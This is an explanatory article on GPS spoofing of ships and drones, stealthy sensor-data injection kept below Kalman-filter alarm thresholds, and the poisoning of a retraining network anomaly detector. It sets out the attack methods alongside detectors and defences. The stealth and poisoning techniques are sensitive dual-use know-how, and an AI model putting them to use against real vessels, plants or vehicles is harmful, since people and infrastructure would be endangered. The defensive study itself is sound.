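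The false drift looked like an ocean current because navigators usually infer currents from GPS. They use dead reckoning to estimate where the ship should be from its heading and speed through the water, then attribute any difference from the GPS position to wind and current. A false sideways drift of half a metre per second therefore looks like a current of that speed, and the natural response is to turn the bow into it, by a little under four degrees at the yacht's speed of about 15 knots.

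A real current doesn't start with a jerk, so the researchers also limited how quickly the drift built up. With a maximum acceleration $u$ and a maximum speed $v$, the offset grows as

$$e_m(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}ut^2 \;\; \text{until } t_c = \frac{v}{u}, \qquad e_m(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}ut_c^2 + v\,(t - t_c) \;\; \text{afterwards}$$

In the subtle stage, the drift's acceleration $u$ was 0.03 metres per second squared and its full speed $v$ was 0.5 metres per second. The drift reaches full speed after about 17 seconds, when the ship is 4 metres off its line. The remaining 196 metres to the 200-metre mark take another 392 seconds, so the whole stage lasts about 6.8 minutes. The same calculation gives about 4.3 minutes for the aggressive stage, which used a higher acceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared.

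| Stage | Sideways speed | True distance from the planned line | Calculated duration | Heading change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 0.5 m/s | 0 to 200 m | 6.8 min | just under 4° |
| Aggressive | 2 m/s | 200 to 700 m | 4.3 min | about 15° |
| Parallel track | 0 | from about 700 m | until the end of the test | none |

The captain kept the displayed position within 200 metres of the line throughout. He knew about the experiment, so it was a better test of the ship's instruments than of whether an unsuspecting crew would notice something wrong.

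The researchers also had an easier job than an outsider would, because their equipment was on board and always had the yacht's true position from its own antenna. An attacker on another vessel would have to follow the target by radar, estimate its planned line and keep the false signals aligned from a distance. Bhatti and Humphreys think this tracking would be easy, since ships routinely measure each other's positions by radar and usually sail in straight lines between waypoints. The attacker also doesn't need to respond to each of the crew's corrections, because the ship follows the false drift closely enough if the drift is slow compared with the ship's steering.

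### Looking for a current that isn't there

Bhatti and Humphreys designed a detector for this kind of attack and later ran it on the data recorded aboard the yacht. A Kalman filter predicts the ship's position from its compass heading, its speed through the water and a running estimate of the current. At regular intervals, the detector applies a chi-squared test to the difference between the predicted position and the GPS position.

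The score covers two quantities, the north and east positions, so it exceeds 5.99 about 5% of the time when the GPS signals are genuine. With a test every 250 seconds, a threshold of 5.99 would cause a false alarm about every 83 minutes. The paper's main example allows one false alarm a month, or about one in 10,000 tests at the same interval, which raises the threshold to about 18.5.

The interval between the detector's tests can be neither too short nor too long. In 10 seconds, a false drift of half a metre per second moves the reported position by 5 metres, which is less than the 6 metres of GPS error that the detector allows for. Over a longer interval the false drift adds up, but the effect of real currents also becomes harder to predict. If the interval is too long, the ship can reach danger before the next test. With seven minutes between tests, the detector could miss the whole subtle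 stage.

To choose the interval between tests, Bhatti and Humphreys calculated the probability that a ship under attack would leave its safe corridor before any alarm, averaged over the moments between tests when the attack might begin. They then looked for the interval that minimised this probability for the most dangerous drift speed. They assumed a corridor of 200 metres to either side, as in a harbour approach with underwater hazards, and drifts of between 0.5 and 2 metres per second. The best interval was about 250 seconds, but even then the ship had a 0.90 probability of leaving the corridor before an alarm in the worst attack.

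A rough calculation with the paper's settings shows why. Over 250 seconds, unpredictable currents could shift the ship by about 40 metres (one standard deviation), while a false drift of 0.5 metres per second amounts to 125 metres. That is about three standard deviations and gives a score of about 10, well below the threshold. At 2 metres per second, the false drift amounts to 500 metres over the same time and the score passes 150.

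The recorded data were consistent with this. The researchers tried five test schedules, with start times 50 seconds apart. None detected the attack during the subtle stage, but four detected it during the aggressive stage, before the yacht was 700 metres off its line. The fifth probably missed it because the aggressive stage lasted only about as long as the interval between tests, so one test came too early to register much of the faster drift and the next came too late. The yacht's speed sensor was also not working, so the detector had to assume a constant 15 knots.

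A larger limit makes detection easier. For slower drifts of 0.1 to 1 metre per second and a limit of 3 kilometres, the best interval was about 100 minutes and the worst-case risk fell to 0.67. With a limit of 7 kilometres or more, that risk was close to zero.

Bhatti and Humphreys doubt that any detector could reliably catch the subtle attack in time if it used only GPS and the other navigation sensors common on ships. They looked for a test that would be best whatever the attacker did, and didn't find one. A detector that adds up small discrepancies over many tests might do somewhat better, but a real current can also push a ship the same way for hours.

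### The Royal Majesty

A cruise liner had already run aground after a similar error, with no attacker involved. In June 1995, the 174-metre Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston, and the cable to its GPS antenna soon came loose. The GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, and neither the crew nor the autopilot detected the change.

The displayed position now depended only on the compass and the speed through the water, so it didn't account for wind or current. The Royal Majesty's crew failed to correct for a real drift, whereas the crew of the White Rose corrected for a current that didn't exist. In both cases the chart showed the ship on course.

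The Royal Majesty's position error grew to 31 kilometres. Near Nantucket, the crew mistook one buoy for another and ignored the absence of a second. When a lookout reported blue and white water ahead, they still trusted the display, and minutes later the ship ran onto shoals. Bhatti and Humphreys point out that GPS had been so reliable until then that the crew had stopped questioning it.

Manufacturers responded by making the loss of a GPS signal more obvious on the bridge, and ships began to carry a second GPS unit as standard. Neither measure helps against spoofing, because the signal never appears to fail and the same false signals deceive both units.

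### Capturing a drone

The drone demonstration that had caught Schofield's attention was in June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the target as a helicopter about five feet long, similar to the ones police forces used. It hovered about 60 feet above the ground while the spoofer transmitted from a hilltop 620 metres away.

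After capturing the GPS receiver, the spoofer made it report that the drone was rising. The flight controller tried to hold the commanded height by flying the drone down towards the ground. A safety pilot was ready to take over.

The drone took its height from an altimeter and ignored the GPS height, but its Kalman filter still used the GPS vertical speed to predict height. The false speed pushed each prediction upwards, and the altimeter readings only partly corrected the error. A sensor can therefore influence an estimate even if the designers have excluded its most obvious measurement.

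Shepard and colleagues consider a receiver fully captured once every false signal has moved two microseconds (about 600 metres) away from the true one or is at least ten times as powerful. In *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing*, Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) consider a drone captured when the spoofer can eventually dictate the drone's estimates of position and velocity. This standard is stricter for a drone that combines GPS with other sensors, because controlling the receiver doesn't automatically mean controlling those estimates.

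Controlling a captured drone is harder still. The drone's flight control normally depends on feedback from its position, which the spoofer has broken. The spoofer's operator has to supply that feedback instead, which requires knowing the drone's true position to within metres at every moment and predicting how its controller will react. Shepard and colleagues found it easy to make a drone crash but difficult to guide it precisely. A yacht responds more slowly and stays afloat if the operator makes a mistake.

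UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* describes the test as the first known unequivocal proof that someone could commandeer a drone by spoofing GPS signals. Iran had captured an American surveillance drone in 2011 and claimed to have used this method, but never substantiated the claim.

Ten years later, Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, tested popular commercial drones from the manufacturers DJI and Autel. They transmitted false signals over the air in a controlled chamber, using a generator that an operator could steer in real time with a keyboard or joystick. The drones were still vulnerable, but full control of their movement again required careful adjustment of the signals from moment to moment. (Cars that combine GPS with several other sensors present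 a related problem.)

### What ships and aircraft face now

GPS interference has since become common, although most of what researchers have measured is much cruder than the White Rose attack. Ships broadcast their GPS positions so that other ships can avoid them. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) studied the positions that more than 367,000 vessels broadcast between late November 2024 and early February 2025.

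The researchers used a Kalman filter to predict each ship's next reported position. They flagged reports that were more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or placed the ship on land. They then looked for places where many independent ships showed such errors at the same time, which rules out a faulty transmitter or a single captain hiding his position.

They found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. Many were near conflicts, including in the Black Sea and the eastern Mediterranean. In some areas, ships appeared to sail in near-perfect circles. In others, their reported positions jumped onto straight lines tens of kilometres long and later jumped back to the true ones. Across the dataset, 2,663 ships had nearly 18,000 episodes of implausible movement, which lasted a median of 40 minutes.

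A transmitter that covers a whole region can't easily produce the smooth capture used on the yacht. Its signals may line up with the true ones at one ship but not at another a few kilometres away, so the reported positions jump. Raymaker and colleagues suggest that the spoofing of ships near Gaza could be a side effect of air defence, though they can't confirm this from position reports.

Crude spoofing can still cause an accident. In May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea and was stuck for more than five weeks. Georgia Tech (2026) attributes the grounding to sudden jumps in the displayed position, which confused the navigators. Raymaker and colleagues found the same spoofing pattern at the same place in data from January 2025. A navigator who realises that GPS is wrong still has to work out the ship's true position, possibly while close to a reef.

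Interference with satellite navigation remains frequent in the Gulf region. The Joint Maritime Information Center's *Update 099 to JMIC Advisory Note* (2026) reported recurring interference in the Arabian Gulf on 24 September. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reported that up to 1,000 ships a day were affected near the Strait of Hormuz in November. Much of this interference is jamming rather than spoofing.

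GPS interference also happens far from any war. On 29 January 2026, at least seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, reported GPS failures, and aircraft over the nearby Channel Islands had similar trouble. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, write that one container ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots. The interference covered more than 100 miles and lasted about an hour. The most likely cause was a scheduled military GPS test. All the ships reached port safely.

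These incidents are weak evidence of how often someone slowly leads a single ship off course. By design, Raymaker and colleagues' method excludes offsets below 5 kilometres, episodes shorter than 30 minutes and interference that affects only one vessel. It would miss a repeat of the attack on the White Rose, which was about 700 metres off its line and was the only ship affected. Raymaker and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound.

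### Checking where the signals come from

A simple limit on speed or position jumps can flag much crude spoofing. A slow walk-off keeps the reported movement plausible, so to catch it a receiver needs to check something else, such as the direction the signals come from. True GPS signals arrive from satellites all over the sky, while signals from a single spoofer all arrive from one direction.

Psiaki and colleagues built a detector that uses two antennas 14 centimetres apart. A signal usually reaches one antenna slightly before the other, so its wave is at a different point in its cycle at each. For a signal that arrives at an angle $\theta$ to the line between the antennas, the difference in cycles is

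$$\Delta\phi = \frac{b}{\lambda}\cos\theta$$

where $b$ is the distance between the antennas and $\lambda$ is the wavelength, about 19 centimetres for the main civilian signal. A satellite in line with the antennas gives a difference of about 0.74 cycles, one at 60 degrees gives 0.37, and one at right angles gives zero. If every signal comes from the same spoofer, all the differences are equal. The detector calculates whether the measured differences fit a spread of directions or a single one.

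In June 2014 the Texas team brought its spoofer back to the White Rose, and a team from Cornell University brought the detector. In the most dramatic test, the spoofer made the yacht appear to leave the Adriatic for Libya at up to 900 knots, on a path through Italy and under the Earth's surface. The detector raised an alarm about 0.3 seconds after the false signals began, and the spoofer didn't start to move the yacht's apparent position until two minutes later. Psiaki and colleagues write that the warning came before the false position was 50 metres from the true one, while Ju (2014), in *Fake GPS signals detected when cruising the high seas*, gives 20 metres.

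The absurd speed did not affect detection, which depends only on the direction the signals come from, so the detector should catch a drift of half a metre per second just as well. The strength of the false signals matters more. In the Libya test they averaged about eleven times the power of the true ones. In another attack, at about eight times the power, the detector wavered around its threshold for more than two minutes and gave a steady alarm only once the false signals had begun to move away. Psiaki and colleagues think the true and false signals interfered with each other during the capture and disturbed the measurements.

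The detector also failed when the spoofer imitated only four of the nine visible satellites, which was enough to give the ship's receiver a false altitude. The method was based on the assumption that either all the signals were false or none were. The ordinary consistency check on satellite distances may help in such cases. Psiaki and colleagues left spoofers with several transmitting antennas to future work.

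A group of drones can look for a related clue, which is that the transmitter is too close to be a satellite. A satellite's signals reach every drone from nearly the same direction, while signals from a transmitter a few kilometres away reach each drone from a different direction. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) tests for the resulting differences in measured distance and frequency. In its simulations of a slow takeover, the test detected 96–100% of attacks within a minute. When the swarm turned and measured frequency precisely, the alarm came after 1.5 seconds, with the swarm 1.5 metres off course. The simulations covered a single takeover speed, but moving the swarm more slowly shouldn't hide the differences, because they depend on how far away the transmitter is.

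Cost has slowed adoption of such defences. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) notes that many methods need special antennas or cryptographic equipment, which limits their use in small private aircraft. It proposes a cheaper check that uses the signal strengths ordinary receivers already measure.

### Signed signals and independent fixes

Satellites can also add a digital signature to their signals, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and which the receiver verifies. The operator can put the signature in the navigation message, which gives the satellite's position, or in the rapid code that the receiver uses to measure distance. In 2012, Shepard and colleagues wrote that the proposals for signing civilian GPS signals were at least several years from use and had no dedicated funding. Europe's Galileo system now signs its navigation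 messages.

The 2012 proposals for signing GPS signals left up to five minutes between checks of each satellite's signal. At the speed of the White Rose's subtle drift, a ship could move nearly 150 metres in that time. A spoofer could also record genuine signals, including their signatures, and rebroadcast them after a delay. GPS World explains that in the simplest version of this attack, the reported position usually jumps when the receiver switches to the stronger, rebroadcast signal, which can alert the user. Shepard and colleagues therefore recommend combining signatures with other checks.

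Signatures and antennas help a receiver reject false signals, but the crew still needs a way to find its position without GPS. It can take a radar or visual bearing on a charted landmark, measure the depth of the water or sight the stars. The positions that other ships broadcast don't provide an independent check because they also come from GPS, as do the headings from the satellite compasses that many ships now carry.

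An independent position check also has to be accurate enough to reveal the error. According to Bhatti and Humphreys, a five-second clock error shifts a star fix by 0.02 degrees of longitude, or about two kilometres near the equator, which is comparable to the method's other errors. A star fix could have revealed the Royal Majesty's 31-kilometre error, but probably not the White Rose's 700-metre error. Radar can be more accurate near land, but its range to the coast is at most about 20 kilometres, and the White Rose was farther out. Radar images often match charts poorly even when nothing is wrong, so many crews don't compare the two or don't trust the comparison.

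Harding reported in November 2026 that shipping companies were nevertheless retraining crews in traditional navigation because of the disruption around Hormuz. Haley and Goward recommend that all crews regularly practise navigating without GPS.

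## False sensor readings kept below the alarm threshold

The yacht's detector missed the slow stage of the attack because real currents could have explained the drift. Operators of power grids, water plants and vehicles face the same problem when an attacker can alter sensor readings on their way to a computer, because the attacker can choose each false value to fit the computer's predictions. How far the attacker can move the computer's estimate depends mostly on how the system responds to an error and whether the detector takes past readings into account.

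### False readings that agree with each other

The control centre of a power grid takes more measurements than it needs and checks that they agree. Liu, Ning and Reiter showed that an attacker can shift the grid's estimated state without changing how well the measurements agree. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) restates the result for an estimator that fits all the readings from one moment together and uses no earlier ones.

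Let $x$ be the true state, $y$ the list of readings, $v$ their noise, and $H$ a matrix that describes how each reading depends on the state, so that $y = Hx + v$. The estimator finds the state $\hat{x}$ that fits the readings best. The residual, $y - H\hat{x}$, is the part of the readings that this state can't explain, and the detector raises an alarm if it is too large. Now suppose the attacker picks any shift $c$ and adds $Hc$ to the readings:

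$$y + Hc = H(x + c) + v$$

The false readings are the same ones that uncompromised sensors would produce if the true state were $x + c$. The estimate moves by $c$ and the residual stays the same, so no threshold on the residual can detect the attack.

For example, two points on a grid might have voltage phase angles of 10 and 14 degrees. The control centre has a reading of each angle and a third reading of their difference, 4 degrees, calculated from the power flowing between them. If the attacker changes only the first reading to 13, the three readings disagree by 3 degrees, and the best fit leaves an error of 1 degree on each. If the attacker also changes the third reading to 1, all three agree again. The attacker has to know how the readings are related and control every sensor that the shift affects. Protecting any two of the three readings would prevent the attack, because two true readings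 determine both angles.

### What changes when the estimator has a memory

A Kalman filter also compares each reading with a prediction based on earlier ones, so false readings have to be consistent over time. To leave this comparison unaffected, the attacker's offset must change from step to step as a real difference in the state would. The offset can stay constant for the position of a parked car, because a car parked 5 metres further along stays there. An extra 5 degrees in a cooling tank should gradually disappear, so a false temperature offset has to shrink at the same rate.

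An attacker can usually leave a small trace, as long as it is too small to trigger the detector. Mo and Sinopoli worked out when such an attacker can increase the error in the system's state estimate without limit. *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jovanov and Pajic, 2017) gives the condition in a general form. The system must have an error that doesn't fade by itself, the attacker must control every sensor that would reveal this error, and the false readings must be able to produce it.

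*A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) distinguishes zero-alarm attacks, which never cross the alarm threshold, from hidden attacks, which cross it as often as ordinary noise does. An operator might notice a zero-alarm attack because the usual false alarms stop. A hidden attack avoids this and can also do more damage. If the detector only checks whether each reading crosses the threshold, the attacker can make the few readings that cross it as false as they like. This works only if the operator dismisses those alarms and the filter still uses the readings.

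### How a small constant shift adds up

The integrated-bias theorem of ud din and colleagues describes an attacker who shifts every innovation by the same small amount $\delta$. At each step the filter moves its estimate by $K\delta$ too much, where $K$ is the gain. The system then carries the earlier errors forward and multiplies them by a number $\lambda$ that depends on its physics. After $n$ steps the average error has the size

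$$K\delta\,(\lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^n)$$

If $\lambda$ is below one, the system damps errors, as with a temperature that returns to that of its surroundings, and the total levels off at $K\delta\lambda/(1-\lambda)$. If $\lambda$ is exactly one, the system preserves errors, as with a vehicle's position or the water level in a tank, and the total grows by the same amount at every step. If $\lambda$ is above one, the system amplifies errors and the total grows geometrically. The table shows the three cases for a $K\delta$ of half a metre.

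| What the system does with an error | $\lambda$ | Error after 10 steps (m) | After 50 steps (m) | After 100 steps (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damps it | 0.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Preserves it | 1 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| Amplifies it | 1.1 | 8.8 | 640 | about 76,000 |

The theorem assumes a linear system and a filter whose gain has settled. When a system has several linked quantities, the sum applies to each independent pattern of error, and preserved errors can increase one another. For instance, an error in a vehicle's estimated speed keeps adding to the error in its estimated position, so the position error grows faster than in the table.

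To keep the innovation shifted by a constant amount, the attacker has to add both $\delta$ and all the error accumulated so far to each true reading. In an amplifying system this falsification grows geometrically, and ud din and colleagues conclude that the attacker loses stealth. Jovanov and Pajic nevertheless count amplifying systems among those open to unlimited error, because they judge stealth by the innovation alone. In practice, stealth depends on what else the defender can see. A controller that holds the estimate steady will make the falsified readings look normal whether or not the system is amplifying, as the yacht's chart did, while the true state moves further and further from the estimate. Any sensor outside the attacker's control would show the difference, very soon in an amplifying system.

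### One attack against two detectors

A worked example shows how much the choice of detector matters. A filter tracks an object whose position wanders at random, so any error in the estimate carries over in full to the next prediction. Between readings the position changes with a variance of 1 square metre, and the sensor's noise has a variance of 2. The filter's prediction variance settles at 2, which gives a gain of $2/(2+2) = 0.5$. The innovation, which is the difference between the reading and the prediction, has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 metres. An attacker who shifts each innovation by 1 metre moves the estimate half a metre per step.

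The simpler detector raises an alarm when a single innovation is more than three standard deviations, or 6 metres, from zero. Without an attack, this happens about once in 370 steps. The attack raises the chance of an alarm from 0.27% to 0.64% per step, because the noise only has to reach 5 metres in the attacker's direction to trigger one. The first alarm comes after about 155 steps on average, by which time the estimate is 78 metres off.

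The other detector uses a cumulative sum, a running total that grows when the innovations keep leaning to one side. If $\nu_k$ is the innovation at step $k$ and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, the total for one direction is

$$C_k = \max\left(0,\; C_{k-1} + \frac{\nu_k}{\sigma} - 0.25\right)$$

and a second total does the same for the other direction. The detector raises an alarm when either passes 8. It subtracts an allowance of 0.25 at each step so that ordinary noise doesn't build up. With these settings it also gives one false alarm in about 370 steps, so the comparison is fair. The attacker's 1-metre shift is half a standard deviation, so the total climbs by about 0.25 per step and passes 8 after about 29 steps, with the estimate 14 metres off.

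| Shift in the innovation (m) | Movement of the estimate per step (m) | Single-reading test: steps to first alarm | Error by then (m) | Cumulative test: steps to first alarm | Error by then (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 353 | 35 | 240 | 24 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 155 | 78 | 29 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 | 44 | 44 | 11 | 11 |

The attacker can respond to the cumulative test by slowing down. A shift of 0.2 metres is only a tenth of a standard deviation, which is less than the allowance, so the total has no upward trend and crosses the threshold only through noise. The first alarm then comes after about 240 steps, by which time the error has reached 24 metres, more than the faster attack achieved. An operator who expects a false alarm about every 370 steps might well dismiss this one.

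If the attacker can choose any small constant shift, the average error at the first alarm can reach about 80 metres with the single-reading test, but only about 25 metres with the cumulative test because it also uses earlier readings. The defender could lower the cumulative test's allowance to catch slower attacks, but would then have to raise its threshold to avoid more false alarms, which would delay detection of faster attacks.

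Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, consider a better-informed attacker who sees the true readings, knows the filter exactly and can cancel the noise. In the example, this attacker could hold every innovation just inside the 6-metre limit and move the estimate by nearly 3 metres per step indefinitely without causing an alarm. Under the cumulative test, the attacker could sustain a constant innovation of only half a metre, which moves the estimate by 0.25 metres per step, but this could also continue indefinitely. However, the innovations would have no scatter, so a check on their variance would expose the attack.

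### Size and direction

Ud din and colleagues establish stealth against tests of residual energy, which score the size of the innovation regardless of its direction. These include the chi-squared test, counts of how often its threshold is exceeded, and cumulative sums of the innovation's size. The cumulative test in the example is not in this group because it adds up signed innovations, so noise in opposite directions cancels while a steady shift accumulates.

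Squaring makes a small shift much harder to see. With one measured quantity, the average chi-squared score under attack is

$$1 + \left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

The 0.2-metre shift raises the average score from 1 to 1.01 and moves the average signed innovation from zero to a tenth of a standard deviation. A defender would have to average about 100 signed innovations, or about 20,000 scores, for the shift to stand out from the noise by one standard deviation. Even for energy tests, the alarm rate stays only approximately normal. The 1-metre shift more than doubled it in the single-reading test, although most operators would need a long record to notice.

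Energy tests, such as the chi-squared test, also constrain attackers more when they remember past scores. Murguia and Ruths compared the chi-squared test with a cumulative sum of chi-squared scores at the same false-alarm rate, against an attacker who controls every sensor and never causes an alarm. In systems that damp errors, the error this attacker can cause is bounded, and in the long run the bound is larger under the chi-squared test by a factor of $\sqrt{\alpha/b}$, where $\alpha$ is that test's threshold and $b$ is the amount the cumulative test subtracts at each step. In their simulated chemical reactor, with three sensors and a 2% false-alarm rate, $\alpha$ was 9.83 and $b$ was 6, so the bound was 28% larger under the chi-squared test. To exploit the cumulative test fully from the start, the attacker would also need to know its current total, which the system doesn't send over the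 network.

*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) defines stealth in a way that doesn't depend on a particular test, though it studies false control signals rather than false sensor readings. It calls an attack strictly stealthy if no detector can do better than a random guess. For attacks that leave some trace, it measures stealth by how quickly the best detector can reduce its false-alarm probability by watching for longer, while still missing few attacks. That probability can fall no faster than about $e^{-\epsilon k}$ after $k$ steps, and a smaller $\epsilon$ means a stealthier attack.

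For a constant shift in the innovation, $\epsilon$ is half of $(\delta/\sigma)^2$, which gives 0.125 for the 1-metre shift and 0.005 for the 0.2-metre shift. If an attacker moves the estimate five times more slowly, even the best detector therefore takes 25 times as long to reach the same level of confidence. In a system that preserves errors, the attacker can build up about five times the error in that time.

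### Damage per false alarm in a water plant

Researchers usually rate a detector by the share of attacks it catches, but this doesn't work against an attacker who adapts to the detector and stays below any threshold, because the detector would always score zero. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, proposed measuring how much damage an undetected attacker can do per unit of time and plotting it against the average time between false alarms. A better detector allows less damage at the same rate of false alarms.

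Researchers tested such attacks on a room-sized water-treatment plant by altering the messages between the sensors and the controllers. In one stage, the controller adds acid when the pH rises above 7.05 and stops when it falls below 6.95. A crude attack that reported a very high pH made the controller keep adding acid, and both a single-reading test and a cumulative test detected it. In another crude attack, the acid pump kept running despite the command to stop, and only the cumulative test detected it.

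The researchers then designed attacks to push the water's pH below 5, at which point it damages the plant's filters and pipes, while staying below the cumulative test's threshold. When the detector used a linear model of the plant, the attacker could do this in less than three minutes. A more detailed nonlinear model improved the detector's predictions, which left less room for false readings. The attack still succeeded, but it took more than five minutes.

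The second target was a water tank. The controller closes the inlet when the sensor reports 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1. The water started at 0.5 metres, and the attacker made the reported level rise more slowly than the true one. If the reported level rises half as fast, the true level has reached 1.1 metres by the time the controller closes the inlet. This system preserves errors, but the attacker has limited time because the attack ends once the reported level reaches 0.8 metres.

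Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks on the tank, averaging 40 minutes each. With the single-reading test, the attacker could spill a lot of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became frequent. The cumulative test prevented a spill with about one false alarm every 170 minutes. That rate is a rough estimate because it is based on about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation. The cumulative test added up the size of the errors without their sign, which suggests that tracking errors over time helps considerably even when their direction is ignored.

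The cumulative test also did better on data from a large working water utility in the United States with more than 100 controllers. The researchers could measure false alarms realistically on this data, but they had to calculate the attacks instead of carrying them out. Predicting each signal from related signals as well as its own past further reduced the possible damage, provided the attacker controlled only one of the signals. Most of the earlier work that Urbina and colleagues surveyed had used tests without memory.

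In simulations of a power grid's frequency control, a controller that reacts to accumulated error could eventually cancel the effect of false commands to equipment. It made no difference to the lasting effect of false sensor readings, because it could not detect the error they caused. False readings are also easier to hide, because the attacker chooses the exact number that the detector receives, whereas the result of a false command depends partly on what electricity consumers do next.

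### An attacker who only has recordings

Most of these analyses assume an attacker who knows the system's equations, the filter and the threshold. That assumption is useful for finding the worst case, but few real attackers would know so much. In their 2026 experiments, ud din and colleagues tested an attacker who has only recordings of normal operation and the ability to read and overwrite some messages on a vehicle's internal network. The attacker trains one neural network to predict the next normal reading and a second to add a false displacement that is as large as possible without looking abnormal.

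The first test used a simulated small electric car changing lanes at 20 kilometres per hour. The attacker falsified only the sensor readings of the car's sideways position. The car left its lane corridor, which extended 0.9 metres to either side, for 3.37 seconds, and its largest deviation was 2.51 metres. During the attack, the chi-squared test raised an alarm on 0.7% of readings, compared with 0.9% normally.

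When the researchers replaced the second network with one that had no memory, the errors grew out of control and the detector caught the attack. This fits the theory, since the attacker must track the accumulated error to hide it. When the attacker had no access to the other sensors' readings, the attack stayed hidden but moved the car only 0.83 metres.

The paper's claim that the attack is indistinguishable from normal operation is too strong. The average chi-squared score fell from 3.01 to 2.21, probably because the generated readings contained less noise than real ones. Over thousands of readings, a detector that also tested for unusually low scores should detect a drop of that size.

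The researchers also tried five published intrusion detectors, each set to flag 1% of normal data. The two that watched only the falsified sensor flagged 0.1% of the attacked samples. The other three compared several sensors and flagged 23% to 28%. The paper counts all five as evaded because each missed about three quarters of the attacked samples or more, even though two had been trained on examples of this attack. But an operator whose detector suddenly flagged a quarter of samples instead of 1% would quickly know something was wrong. The paper reports no test against a cumulative sum of signed innovations, so how well the attack would do against one is unknown.

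In the last test, a computer simulated a truck in real time and exchanged messages over a real vehicle network. The truck drove over hills on cruise control, at set speeds between 30 and 90 kilometres per hour. The attack pushed its speed up to 7.7 kilometres per hour above normal, and the detector's score crossed the threshold in only 0.43% of samples. The test shows that the method can run fast enough for real network hardware, but not that it would work on a real truck. The attacker also had the advantage of training on data from the same simulator.

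### Authenticating a few of the readings

These vehicle attacks work only if the attacker can overwrite messages unnoticed. A sensor can prevent this by adding an authentication code, computed from the message and a secret key, for the receiver to check. However, a message on a basic vehicle network carries only 64 bits of data, which leaves little room for a code, and if every sensor adds a code to every message, the network may not have time to deliver them all.

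Jovanov and Pajic showed that authenticating only some of the readings is enough to limit the error. When the attacker can't alter a reading, the whole accumulated error appears in the innovation. If the attacker in the worked example has moved the estimate by 10 metres after 20 steps, an authentic reading would fall about 10 metres, or five standard deviations, from the prediction. Even the single-reading test would almost certainly raise an alarm. An attacker who wants to stay hidden must bring the estimate back before the next authentic reading arrives.

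The proof covers an attacker who controls all the sensors and knows when the authenticated readings will come. The error stays bounded as long as the gap between authenticated readings never exceeds a fixed maximum. Some systems need several authenticated readings in a row, because one doesn't reveal every kind of error. If the attacker doesn't know the schedule, single readings are always enough, because the attacker has to be ready for one at every step.

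In one case study, a filter estimated a vehicle's position and speed 100 times per second, and the designers could tolerate errors of half a metre in position and half a metre per second in speed. The detector accumulated residual energy over time, and the attacker could raise the detector's alarm probability by at most 0.1 percentage points. Without authentication, the attacker could exceed the combined error limit in four steps, or 0.04 seconds. Authenticating every 30th reading, about 3.3% of the total, kept the error within the limit, but authenticating every 35th did not.

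Authentication helps only if the receiver doesn't put authenticated readings through an ordinary gate, which rejects true readings after a walk-off. When a reading that the receiver knows is authentic disagrees with its estimate, it can conclude that the estimate is wrong.

An authentication code proves only that nobody altered the message after the sensor sent it. If the attacker gives the sensor itself false input, for example by sending false satellite signals to a receiver, the sensor will attach a valid code to a false reading. The defender then needs an independent reading from a different sensor.

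## A detector that retrains on its attacker's data

In the sensor attacks, the detector's range of normal behaviour stayed fixed, and the attacker had to keep false readings within it. But many security systems regularly relearn what is normal from recent data, because ordinary network traffic, email and software change over time. An attacker who can add to that data can gradually shift what the system treats as normal, which researchers call poisoning, and then carry out an attack that would have raised an alarm at the start.

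In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied the poisoning of a detector that monitors traffic on an internet backbone. Nelson's doctoral dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), describes the experiments in detail.

### Raising false traffic week by week

The detector looks for floods of traffic that an attacker sends to overwhelm a target. Every five minutes it receives the volume of traffic on each link in the network. These volumes tend to rise and fall together, so principal component analysis can summarise most of their variation with a few patterns. Four patterns were enough for Abilene, an American research network with 12 main nodes.

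The detector treats variation that fits these patterns as normal. If $x$ is the list of link volumes, $c$ their average and $P$ a matrix that picks out the part that fits the patterns, the unexplained part is

$$r = (I - P)(x - c)$$

The detector raises an alarm if the squared length of $r$ is too large. A flood adds traffic along one route through the network. The whole flood appears in $r$ if the route's direction is at right angles to all the normal patterns, but only half of it appears if the angle is 30 degrees.

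The attacker reduces this angle by sending junk traffic along the same route while the detector collects its training data. The amount of junk has to vary because the method measures variation, which a constant increase doesn't change. In the most practical version, the attacker watches one link where traffic enters the network and adds junk when that link is already busy. The detector retrains every week on the previous week's traffic, so it learns the extra variation as a normal pattern.

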